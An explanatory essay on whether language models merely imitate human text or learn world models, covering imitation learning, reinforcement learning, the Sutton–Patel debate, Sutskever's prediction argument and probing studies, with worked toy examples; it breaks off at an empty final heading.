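# Do current AI systems imitate or model the world? The evidence, and what it implies for generalisation

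## What imitation, world models and generalisation mean

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short word or a piece of one). A program generates text by drawing one token from those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the process. Companies first fit these models to enormous quantities of existing text, most of it by human authors, and then train them further on the results of the models' own attempts at problems. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe two poles of opinion among researchers about what this training produces. One is that the network superficially mimics its training data, and the other is that it builds an internal model of whatever process generated the data. They also report heated conversations in which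 nobody could tell what the disagreement was.

Generalisation means performance on cases outside the training data. It is fairly easy when the new cases come from the same source as the training data, and much harder when they are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the training data. A system that imitates depends on examples close to the case at hand, while a system with a model of how things work might handle a case that nobody demonstrated.

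A toy example illustrates the vocabulary. A building has four rooms in a ring, in the order mailroom, office, lab and kitchen, with a door between each pair of neighbours. A delivery robot must carry parcels from the mailroom to the lab. The route through the office takes two minutes, one for each door. The route through the kitchen takes three, one to reach the kitchen and two to cross from there to the lab. The robot has recorded a human guide making the trip many times. The guide goes through the office on nine trips in ten and through the kitchen on the other, to get coffee.

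### Copying the guide

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. The usual notation is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what a demonstrator did, and as Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define it, the learner observes no reward and has only the demonstrations to go on. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the problem as ordinary prediction. *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper on scheduling problems, gives the standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

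$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded steps, $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the situation and the demonstrator's action at step $i$, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The formula gives the average, over all recorded steps, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrator's action.

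In the mailroom, a policy that picks the office door with probability 0.9 and the kitchen door with probability 0.1 has a loss of about 0.33 (using natural logarithms). A coin-flip policy has a loss of 0.69. A policy that picks the office door with probability 0.99 has a loss of 0.47, worse than the 0.9 policy, because every coffee trip adds a large penalty. The loss is lowest when the policy matches the guide's frequencies, including the coffee trips, and the formula has no term for whether parcels arrive.

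Next-token prediction is the same calculation applied to text. Foster and colleagues treat the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the text with that token added as the new situation. Substituting these into the formula above gives the standard objective for training a language model. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the first stages of language-model training as mainly imitation learning.

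The equivalence is mathematically exact, but it leaves open who or what the model imitates. Web text has millions of authors, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that a policy cloned from mixed data approximates the mixture, which need not match any one demonstrator. Some tokens also aren't anybody's choice. Suppose the robot's log of a trip reads "mailroom, office door, office, lab door, lab". Predicting "office door" after "mailroom" means predicting what the guide will do, while predicting "office" next means predicting where that door leads, which is a fact about the building. More generally, Zhu explains that when a sequence alternates observations and actions, one next-token loss trains both a policy and a model of the environment. But Zhu warns that a model can produce plausible sequences without accurately predicting the results of an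 unfamiliar action.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system on the rewards that follow from its own actions. The aim is to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right]$$

where $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$ and $H$ is the number of steps. The small $\pi$ on the expectation marks the main difference from cloning. The average runs over the trips that the robot itself would make under its current policy, where the cloning loss averages over the guide's trips. Researchers call data from the learner's own behaviour on-policy data.

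Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses one point for each minute it takes. A trip through the office then earns 8 points and a trip through the kitchen earns 7. A perfect clone of the guide averages 7.9, because it goes through the kitchen one time in ten, as the guide does. Training it on more recordings of the same guide would not raise that average. Reinforcement learning can raise it to 8 by eliminating the coffee detour through the kitchen.

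Many RL methods use a value function, which gives the total future reward to expect from a given situation under a given policy. For the clone, the value of standing in the mailroom is 7.9, and the value of standing in the office, with one minute still to go, is 9. A second version of the value function also fixes the first action, giving 8 for the office door and 7 for the kitchen door. The robot can pick the better door by comparing these two numbers, without knowing where either door leads. Methods that learn policies or values directly from experience in this way are called model-free. Model-based methods also predict what each action will do and use those predictions to plan.

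### Two things people call a world model

That prediction is a transition model, which takes the present state and an action and gives the next state, or a probability for each possible next state. For the delivery robot it is a table of eight entries, one for each of the two doors in each of the four rooms, with lines such as "mailroom, office door: office". A state representation is internal information only about how things are now, for instance that the robot is in the office and holding a parcel. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, assembles an agent from the same four parts: policy, value function, state representation and transition model.

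The idea of an inner model is much older than current AI systems. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism might carry "a 'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions" in its head, and use it to try out alternatives before committing to one. He compared this to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations of different frequencies so that its output rises and falls as the tide does. Craik called something a model if it shared this kind of "relation-structure" with what it imitates. He expected any such model to break down somewhere, because it differs from what it imitates. His small-scale model includes the organism's own possible actions, so in today's terms it is a transition model.

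The term "world model" is now used more loosely, and the survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition. In model-based reinforcement learning, it still means a learned transition model and a reward predictor, and the Dreamer and JEPA designs are close to this meaning. But people now also apply the term to video generators that don't represent actions at all.

Li and colleagues deliberately choose the weaker sense, the state representation, and leave the effects of actions aside. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. Write $w$ for the true state of the room, $\alpha(w)$ for the camera image and $f_1(\alpha(w))$ for the activity inside the network. The network contains a world model if some simple function $g$ recovers a simplified description of the room, $\varphi(w)$, such as the robot's position on a floor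 plan:

$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi(w)$$

In practice $g$ is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read a chosen fact from another model's internal activations. The probe has to be simple, or it might compute the fact itself instead of reading it from the activations. Li and colleagues call a world model learned only if no equally simple function can read the same fact directly from the input. If the room's name were painted on every wall, for example, finding the name inside the network would show very little. A robot's network can pass these tests for which room it is in and still hold no information about where the doors lead.

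### What happens when someone locks a door

Now lock the door between the office and the lab.

The clone still walks into the office nine times in ten. Every recorded trip continues from there through the lab door, so the robot pushes at it. The recordings don't determine what the robot does next. No recorded trip contains a locked door, so the loss has no term for one, and a policy of pushing forever fits the guide's trips exactly as well as a policy of turning back after two tries. Which policy training produces depends on the learner's inductive bias, the kind of solution it tends towards when the data allow several.

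The robot that learned by model-free RL does worse than the clone at first. It had correctly stopped using the kitchen route, so all its trips now end at the locked door, while the clone still delivers the parcels it takes on coffee runs. The RL robot will switch back to the kitchen route only if it keeps learning, because the wasted minutes will then lower its estimate for the office door until its estimate for the kitchen is higher.

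A robot with the table of doors deletes one entry and searches again. It goes from the office back to the mailroom, through the kitchen and into the lab. The trip takes five minutes in all, ignoring the time spent at the door, and earns a reward of 5. On the next trip it goes to the kitchen first and earns 7. It finds the detour without a demonstration or trial and error.

The third robot plans well only if its table is accurate. If the table listed a door between office and kitchen that doesn't exist, the robot would drive into a wall. The clone would have coped with the locked door if the guide had once met one and walked round it. A policy can also depend on the whole history of a trip and not just on the current room, so a clone with fixed weights may behave differently after a failed push than before it. An observer who sees one successful detour therefore can't tell which robot made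 it. This problem is especially hard with language models, because their training text contains a vast number of examples of people getting round obstacles.

### How a 2026 language model is made

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists the sources of this data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text that other models helped to produce. Because of the synthetic data, "imitating people" is only roughly accurate even at this stage.

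The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model further on example answers, using the same loss, to teach it to respond to a request instead of merely continuing a document. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an openly released model for mathematics and search, describes counting the loss only on the assistant's own tokens. The model reads a search tool's reply as part of the text, but this stage doesn't train it to predict that reply. This kind of fine-tuning therefore trains only the policy, whereas pretraining also trains the model to predict the environment's side of an exchange.

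Reinforcement learning comes next, in two main varieties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its score serves as the reward, so the reward reflects human judgement. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by testing whether a mathematical result is right. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one such stage covering terminal use, software engineering, search, mathematics, code and several other kinds of task, in which the model makes 16 attempts at each problem.

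The method there compares the attempts with one another. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct and each correct one earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 fail, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is why *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, says that RL "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". RL depends on attempts that the imitation stages made at least occasionally likely. The classic recipe ties RL even more closely to imitation by constraining the policy to stay close to the fine-tuned model.

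*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also describes the environment in language-model RL as unusually simple, because the next state is just the earlier tokens plus the new ones. That holds when a model works alone on a proof. When the model types commands into a terminal, the computer's reply is also added to the text, which gives the model evidence about something outside its own output.

After training, the developer releases the model, and its weights mostly stay fixed while people use it. It can still respond to what it has just read in a conversation, such as an error message. The model isn't a pure imitator, because part of its training depended on whether its own attempts worked. But it also doesn't learn from experience the way an animal does, because it began with an enormous amount of other people's text and its weights mostly stop changing after release.

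### Three separate questions

People arguing about these systems often conflate three questions: what signal a system was trained on, what it represents internally, and how it behaves when conditions change. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others.

A network's training signal doesn't determine what it represents internally. Li and colleagues cite work by Wijmans and colleagues, who found evidence of internal maps in navigation agents trained by model-free RL with no explicit world model. A network trained only to copy the guide might also learn to represent the building's layout, if that were an efficient way to predict the next door.

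Good performance doesn't show how a system works internally. Li and colleagues observe that a programmer could write a lookup table of move sequences that correctly predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe, and that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for the table to cover every case, so no test within the game could distinguish it from a model. In a larger domain the table would have gaps, but a test would reveal them only if it included a case the table lacks.

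Having an internal model guarantees little about how a system will behave when conditions change. The vacuum cleaner's floor plan may be accurate, but the part of the network that drives the motors may use it poorly, or the plan may be accurate only for rooms like those in training. Showing that a network represents the board, the room or the map is therefore evidence on the second question, but answering the third requires changing the conditions, for example by locking a door, and observing what the system does.

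## The view that language models only imitate people

The best-known defender of the view that language models mimic people is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his part in founding modern reinforcement learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview of September 2025, got him to defend it at length. Sutton took it up again in 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The case has four premises:

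1. A language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen.
2. It has no goal, so there is no ground truth against which to check what it says.
3. Its weights don't change when something unexpected happens.
4. Nothing in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, favours solutions that generalise well.

In the 2026 interview, Sutton called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimated that the fluent use of language makes up 20 or 25 per cent of intelligence. He doubts that the same kind of training will produce the rest.

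### Predicting people and predicting the world

Sutton uses "world model" in the strict sense of a transition model. People have such models, and he says a language model only mimics those people.

Patel objected that a model trained on next-token prediction does predict what comes next and is corrected when it is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is an action, what the model should say, which is different from the world's response to that action.

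Each of them is thinking of part of the training data. Much text, like the delivery robot's log, records both what somebody did and what happened as a result, and pretraining trains the model to predict both. The first premise is therefore too strong as a description of pretraining. It fits supervised fine-tuning better, at least where developers compute the loss only on the assistant's own tokens. Sutton can still argue that the outcomes in the text followed from actions other people chose, and that a model could predict those outcomes well but still misjudge the results of its own actions.

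Part of this dispute is about what "world model" means. Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, granted that nobody specifically trains language models to predict how their actions will affect the world. But he objected that denying them the term for that reason defines a world model by the process supposed to produce it and ignores what the models can do. If a world model has to come from the learner's own actions, the first premise is true of every pretrained model by definition. If it only has to predict outcomes correctly, the premise can be tested, for example by describing an unfamiliar action to a model and comparing its forecast with what happens. Patel's summary of Sutton's position includes a more ambitious test, with the expectation that a model trained only on text from before 1900 probably wouldn't come up with relativity.

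### Goals and ground truth

Sutton uses a definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. Sutton says a language model in a conversation gets no feedback about the right thing to say, because nothing defines what the right thing is. For the same reason, he rejects the common idea that pretraining gives a model a good prior, meaning a set of initial beliefs for later experience to correct. He argues that a belief has to be about something that could turn out true or false, and he sees nothing of that kind in the language-model setup.

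Patel proposed next-token prediction as the language model's goal. Sutton replied that predicting tokens doesn't influence them, so it can't be a goal about the world. In his follow-up, Patel described imitation learning as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, in which the model guesses a token and is rewarded based on how good the guess was.

The mathematics supports about half of this. Suppose a model earns 1 when the token it draws matches the text and 0 otherwise. If the text has token $a^*$, the expected reward is $\pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)$. Its gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest, is

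$$\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s) = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)$$

The last factor is the direction that next-token prediction follows, so on any single token the two methods push the weights the same way. But the reward-based method barely moves them when the model gave the correct token a low probability. Over many tokens the two methods lead to different policies. A delivery robot rewarded for matching the guide's choice of door would always pick the office and match on 90 per cent of trips. A perfect clone of the guide would go for coffee on one trip in ten and match on only 82 per cent. Under both methods, the guess has no consequences because the recorded text continues in the same way whatever the model guessed, which is what Sutton was objecting to.

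Patel's better example was a model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning. It does seem to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton accepted that systems can have the goal of finding a proof, but called mathematics a special case. He argued that working out the consequences of given assumptions is like planning with known rules, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned".

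Under that answer, the second premise applies only to pretraining, and no longer to models trained by reinforcement on checked answers. The distinction is also hard to maintain, because a model that runs a program and reads the error message learns from something that happened, and its reward depends on whether the program worked. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) themselves cite coding agents of this kind as an early sign of the change they want. The premise then leaves a testable claim that the method will stall where nobody can write a checker and the consequences take months to arrive.

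Sutton restated the point in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued that generative AI imitates well but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. A proof checker or a test suite can evaluate them, though from outside the model. Patel, making the strongest case he could for Sutton's view, called training environments that use such checks "human furnished playgrounds", built to teach skills that people had picked in advance.

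### Weights that never change

A language model can answer a question about what a user will probably say next. Sutton told Patel that this isn't a substantive prediction, because if the user says something different, the model won't be surprised, by which he meant that it won't adjust. Patel replied that models do adjust inside the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at once. A model working on a mathematics problem will start on one approach, write that it was a mistake and try another.

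Javed answered this in the Sequoia Capital interview. He said that new context changes the model's state, and that the model already learned in training how to respond to such states. The network itself doesn't change. As an example of the ability that models lack, he described people who lose proprioception, the sense of how one's body is positioned. At first they can't walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by looking at their feet, which means their brains have discarded something that had been reliable for decades.

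Sutton's writing doesn't settle whether adapting in context counts as learning. A footnote in Silver and Sutton allows a reinforcement learning algorithm to adapt "by any means", and gives updating the weights and adapting in context as examples. Nobody in the debate denies that the weights of most current products stay fixed during ordinary use. Researchers can measure how well context can make up for this, for instance by testing whether a model with six months of notes on a client serves that client as well as a person who has spent six months on the job.

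Developers could keep training the weights after release. Javed says the naive version of this fails because updating a whole network on one new example damages what it learned before, a problem usually called catastrophic forgetting. Companies get round it by collecting data from thousands of users and updating on the whole batch. Javed accepts that Cursor, which makes programming tools, does real continual learning this way with its code-completion model, but he calls the method inefficient because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everybody else's data.

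Patel also takes seriously the gap between how models and people learn. A reward for success or failure gives a model about one bit of information per attempt, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long, while people learn from everything they see during an attempt. He suggests that a model could learn to use supervised fine-tuning on itself as a tool, but takes no position on whether this would work. Researchers have told him that the simplest scheme, fine-tuning on every token the model observes, works poorly.

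Sutton thinks continual learning is unavoidable because of what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Javed points out that the two largest AI systems in existence couldn't fully model each other, because they would be equally complex. Every agent must therefore rely on severe approximations, and the best ones depend on which part of the world it is in. For example, nobody can prepare a new employee in advance for a particular client's preferences. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise the idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, where the agent is a computation inside its environment.

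Sonya Huang, one of the Sequoia interviewers, asked whether synthetic data could fill the gap. Sutton called relying on it a big mistake, because any program that generates such data describes a tiny world compared with the real one. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, where somebody would have to understand the problem before they could produce the right data. Huang then raised self-driving cars, which companies have trained largely in simulation with good results. Javed didn't dispute the results but asked how many engineers had spent their time finding where the simulator differed from the road. He said an agent that learned its own simulator could make those corrections itself.

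The hypothesis is hard to deny, but it shows only that no fixed system can be optimal everywhere, which is less than Sutton's argument needs. A fixed system with a long context might still be good enough for most of the work people want done, and the car example suggests that engineers can sometimes do the updating instead of the machine.

### What gradient descent prefers

Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Sutton objects that it has no further effect once the training problems are solved. If a set of problems has only one solution, gradient descent will find it, and he doesn't count that as generalisation. If there are several solutions and only some carry over to new cases, he sees nothing in the algorithm that favours those. He says that where deep learning does generalise well, it is because researchers tinkered with it until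 it did.

A small example shows what is right in this view. Suppose a model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and the answer 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly, but gradient descent starting from zero always changes both weights by the same amount, so it ends at $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. The model will then be right about new cases if both inputs matter equally, and wrong if only the first one matters. Sutton allows that training favours some solutions over others (he told Patel that generalisation of some kind always happens), but he denies that anything makes those solutions generalise well.

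Patel cited the progress of language models as counter-evidence. Earlier models failed at basic arithmetic, while later ones solve olympiad problems that require many different techniques. Programmers also find that coding agents increasingly choose sensible designs when many designs would pass the tests. Sutton replied that nobody can tell how much these models had to generalise, because nobody knows what they were trained on. This is a fair point about method, but without knowing the training data, he can't conclude that they generalise badly either.

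His positive evidence is catastrophic forgetting, which he treats as bad generalisation from new training to old tasks. Loss of plasticity, in which a network that keeps training gradually becomes worse at learning anything new, is related evidence. Lecture slides from McGill University (2026) cite findings of it in both deep reinforcement learning and ordinary supervised networks. But these are failures of networks that train on one thing after another, so they give little evidence about how a model trained once, on a mixture of everything, will handle an unfamiliar problem. This premise is the most plainly empirical of the four. A controlled test needs training data that fit two rules equally well and new cases on which the rules disagree. Experiments comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning have roughly this design.

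### Whether children imitate

Patel assumed that children begin by imitating and move on to trial and error later. Sutton said "of course not". He said infants wave their hands and move their eyes about without anyone showing them how. He also said that supervised learning doesn't occur in nature, and that if we understood a squirrel we would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. When Patel brought up school, Sutton called it an exception that nobody should base a theory on.

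Patel then described the work of Joseph Henrich, who studies how human cultures evolve. An Arctic hunter has to find a seal, make the bait, kill the animal and prepare the meat so that it isn't poisonous. No individual could reason out the whole procedure. In Henrich's account, cultures arrived at it over many generations, and each generation has to copy its elders before it can improve on what they did. Sutton surprised Patel by agreeing, but he insisted that such copying is a small addition to the trial-and-error learning and prediction that people share with other animals.

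The two of them were using "imitation" differently. Behaviour cloning needs examples of the outputs the learner has to produce, and a child's outputs are muscle movements. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said that a teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris but can't tell her how to move her tongue to say it. Javed added that if he copied the movements of Sutton's mouth, he would make a different sound, because his body is different. Sutton is probably right that children don't imitate in this strict sense. Henrich's hunters copy a sequence of steps, but each has to learn by practice how to carry them out.

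A child can't learn by cloning because nobody can supply the right muscle commands. This obstacle doesn't apply to language models, whose outputs are tokens, because the web supplies trillions of them. The facts about children show that intelligence can develop without cloning, but they don't settle whether it can also develop through cloning. Patel compares supervised learning and human cultural learning to planes and birds.

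In July 2026 Sutton told Chinese reporters that a baby examining its toys sets itself small problems, notices when it has nothing more to learn from a toy, gets bored and moves on (Jin 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*). He would like AI agents to do the same, with their own learning progress as a source of reward. Silver has a similar idea, and Physics World describes him showing an audience in Heidelberg a sped-up video of a baby playing with its toys.

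### The bitter lesson

Sutton's suspicion of human data goes back to a widely quoted essay. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern that recurred in several fields over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge into a system, which helped at first but later held the system back, until a more general method using far more computation overtook it. In chess, this was massive search, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Go, it was search combined with learning from self-play, some 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained hand-built knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

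Many people read Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" as an argument for ever larger language models. Sutton now describes these models as both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They let developers use enormous amounts of computation, as the essay recommends, but they depend on a limited supply of human text. They differ somewhat from the essay's cases, because the chess and speech researchers wrote human knowledge into their systems by hand, whereas a language model acquires it through a general learning method.

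Patel asked why researchers couldn't start with a language model and add experience afterwards. He borrowed an analogy from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who compared pretraining data to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels will run out, but no civilisation could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. AlphaGo began with human games and was still superhuman, although AlphaZero, which used none, was stronger. Sutton conceded that starting from human data isn't bad in principle, but said, "In practice, it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that people become psychologically attached to the approach they began with.

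This is a forecast about research communities based on a handful of historical cases, and Sutton doesn't claim more for it. He told Patel that the lesson describes one 70-year period and needn't hold for the next. Javed was more conciliatory in 2026, saying that developers can do as much pretraining as they like and that the big disagreement is about not letting the models learn afterwards. But he doesn't think anyone can add that ability to an existing model. The algorithms he has in mind learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge, so a developer would have to use them to train a new foundation model from scratch.

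### The agent Sutton wants to build

Sutton instead proposes an agent with a policy, a value function, a transition model and a perception component that builds the state representation from the stream of sensations.

The value function lets an agent learn long before a distant reward arrives. Sutton's example is a chess player who takes a piece, feels more confident of winning, and becomes more likely to play such moves again because of that rise in confidence. The method is called temporal-difference learning, and its central quantity is

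$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the value before the step, $r$ the reward for the step and $V(s')$ the value after it. The cloned delivery robot expects 7.9 points in the mailroom. Walking to the office costs one point and leads to a room worth 9, so $\delta$ is $-1 + 9 - 7.9 = 0.1$, and the robot becomes slightly more inclined to go that way. The kitchen is worth 8, which makes $\delta$ equal to $-0.9$. The robot can learn to avoid the detour at the first door, before it has delivered anything.

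The transition model learns from everything the agent observes, and reward is only a small part of that. According to Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, Sutton said in a Shanghai talk that the model should answer questions such as "if I take this job, will I be happy?" Sutton doesn't picture it as a physics simulator.

Silver and Sutton use these ideas to predict that agents will have continuous experience lasting years, act through sensors and software as well as conversation, plan by predicting the effects of their own actions, and learn from grounded rewards. A reward is grounded if it comes from the consequences of an action. For example, an expert's rating of a cake is grounded if they have eaten the cake, but not if they have only read the recipe. Human feedback can therefore still be part of the reward. In one scheme, a user asks to get fitter, a network converts their heart rate, sleep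 and step counts into a reward, and feedback on the user's satisfaction is used to gradually correct the network.

Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the 2024 olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. This fits Patel's view of imitation as a starting point at least as well as it fits Sutton's view.

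Both men have since left their employers to pursue the programme. Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in seed funding, the largest seed round for a European start-up (*Era of Experience*, 2026). Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* said that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a sufficient foundation. But in his announcement, Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas (quoted in The Next Web, *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own*).

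One of those ideas gives every weight its own step size, which sets how much a single example can change it. Standard gradient descent corrects an error by adjusting all the weights, including those that respond only to noise. Oak Lab's first research post describes an algorithm, NetworkIDBD, that learns which inputs are predictive, and The Next Web reports that in the lab's tests it found the real pattern where the standard method absorbed noise. If most step sizes are tiny, a new example also does little damage to what the network has already learned. A second algorithm, continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the random variety the network started with. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" by combining methods like these. Oak Lab's methods learn from data as it arrives, without storing or replaying it, according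 to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*.

The full design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a learned skill for reaching a subgoal. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk by Sutton, describes a cycle in which the agent constructs a feature of its situation, sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, learns an option that does so, learns a model of what the option leads to, and plans with the model. For example, a delivery robot might start to notice whether a door is open, learn to open doors, learn how long that takes, and then plan routes in which opening a door is a single step.

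Oak Lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. Javed says this is impossible with current technology, since holding that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He also expects early versions of the new methods to perform worse than language models. Sutton said in Shanghai that nobody can implement OaK in full yet, and that artificial general intelligence might take another five, ten or even twenty years.

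## The view that predicting text well requires modelling what produced it

Sutton contrasts predicting what a person would say with predicting what will happen. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, made the best-known argument that the first task includes much of the second. People write in response to the world. A nurse records a high temperature because the patient has a fever, and a reporter writes that a bridge is closed after it closes. A system that predicts the next word as well as possible therefore has to keep track of the patient and the bridge, as well as how nurses and reporters write. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, relays Sutskever's short version, that text is the shadow of the causal processes behind it, so learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes.

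Zhu points out that the same training objective can also require working backwards to predict the action that must have come between two situations. For example, an accident report may describe the flood first and name the open valve only at the end.

### The best possible predictor

The phrase "as well as possible" has an exact meaning here. Write $x_{1:t}$ for the text so far and $z$ for a hidden cause, meaning anything not visible in the text that affects what comes next. The ideal predictor works out what each possible cause would lead to and averages the results:

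$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_z P(x_{t+1} \mid z, x_{1:t})\; P(z \mid x_{1:t})$$

The last factor is the posterior probability of the cause, which is its probability given the text so far. Bayes' rule supplies it:

$$P(z \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(x_{1:t} \mid z)\,P(z)}{\sum_{z'} P(x_{1:t} \mid z')\,P(z')}$$

Suppose somebody secretly picks one of two coins, each equally likely to be chosen, and tosses it repeatedly. The first coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. The first two tosses are heads. The first coin gives two heads with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.01, so the posterior probability that the first coin was picked is 0.81/0.82, or 0.988. The probability that the next toss is heads is then 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or 0.89.

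In bits (logarithms to base 2), a predictor that ignores the coin and always answers 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit per toss, while one that knows which coin it is has an average loss of 0.47. Over a hundred tosses, their total losses are 100 bits and about 47 bits. The Bayesian predictor starts without knowing which coin it is, but it always gives the actual sequence at least half the probability that the informed predictor gives it, so its total loss over the whole run is at most one bit higher. Nearly all of the possible improvement comes from finding out which coin it is.

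In real text, the counterpart of the coin might be the author's native language, the rules of chess, or whether the narrator is lying. The formulas don't specify how a network stores what it has inferred. In the coin game, each head multiplies the odds on the first coin by 9 and each tail divides them by 9, so a program could make the best possible predictions by tracking only the number of heads minus the number of tails. Whether such a program has a model of the coin depends partly on how "model" is defined, but that one number contains all the evidence about the coin that the tosses provide.

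### What networks trained on hidden processes contain

Now suppose that somebody swaps the coins with probability 0.1 between tosses. This is a hidden Markov process, in which a hidden state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state, and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. The ideal predictor has to allow for swaps, so after two heads it gives a third head a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.89.

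Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences from processes of this kind (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024). One process had three hidden states. A posterior over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The points that an ideal predictor can reach form a fractal. The researchers calculated these posteriors and fitted a linear probe to predict them from the network's activations. The probe's output reproduced the fractal, although the network was trained only on the symbols.

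In a second process, some posteriors imply the same probabilities for the next symbol and differ only in those for later symbols. The network distinguished these posteriors too, though the researchers had to combine several layers to read them. Training on next-symbol prediction can therefore teach a network about symbols further ahead.

Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) then studied how transformers do the updating. Bayes' rule can be applied to one symbol at a time, but attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from earlier positions, processes the symbols in parallel. They found that the first attention layer performs a restricted version of the Bayesian update and later layers refine it.

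These are unusually direct tests of Sutskever's argument, because the researchers built the hidden process themselves and could calculate the right answer. The conditions were also about as favourable as possible, since the process had only a few states and the researchers could generate as much data as they wanted. Web text, by contrast, has far too many hidden causes for any network to track them all.

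Some evidence comes from full-size models. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) describes work at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts line breaks. The hidden cause of the breaks is the width of the column. The network tracks how many characters into the line it is and compares that count with its estimate of where lines end. It represents the counts as positions along a helix in a six-dimensional space and compares them by a kind of rotation. Othello-GPT, a network that learned from lists of moves in a board game, similarly keeps track of the board.

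Astral Codex Ten uses the line-break result to argue that people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" are confusing the training task with the mechanism it produced. Evolution selected human brains for reproduction, yet people don't think about reproduction when they do a mathematics problem. According to the theory of predictive coding, brains also learn by predicting their next sensory input. The comparison shows that a simple training task can produce a complex mechanism, but not that the mechanism is a world model in Sutton's sense. A brain's sensory input includes the results of its own movements, whereas a pretraining corpus doesn't include the results of anything the model did.

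### Predictors and simulators

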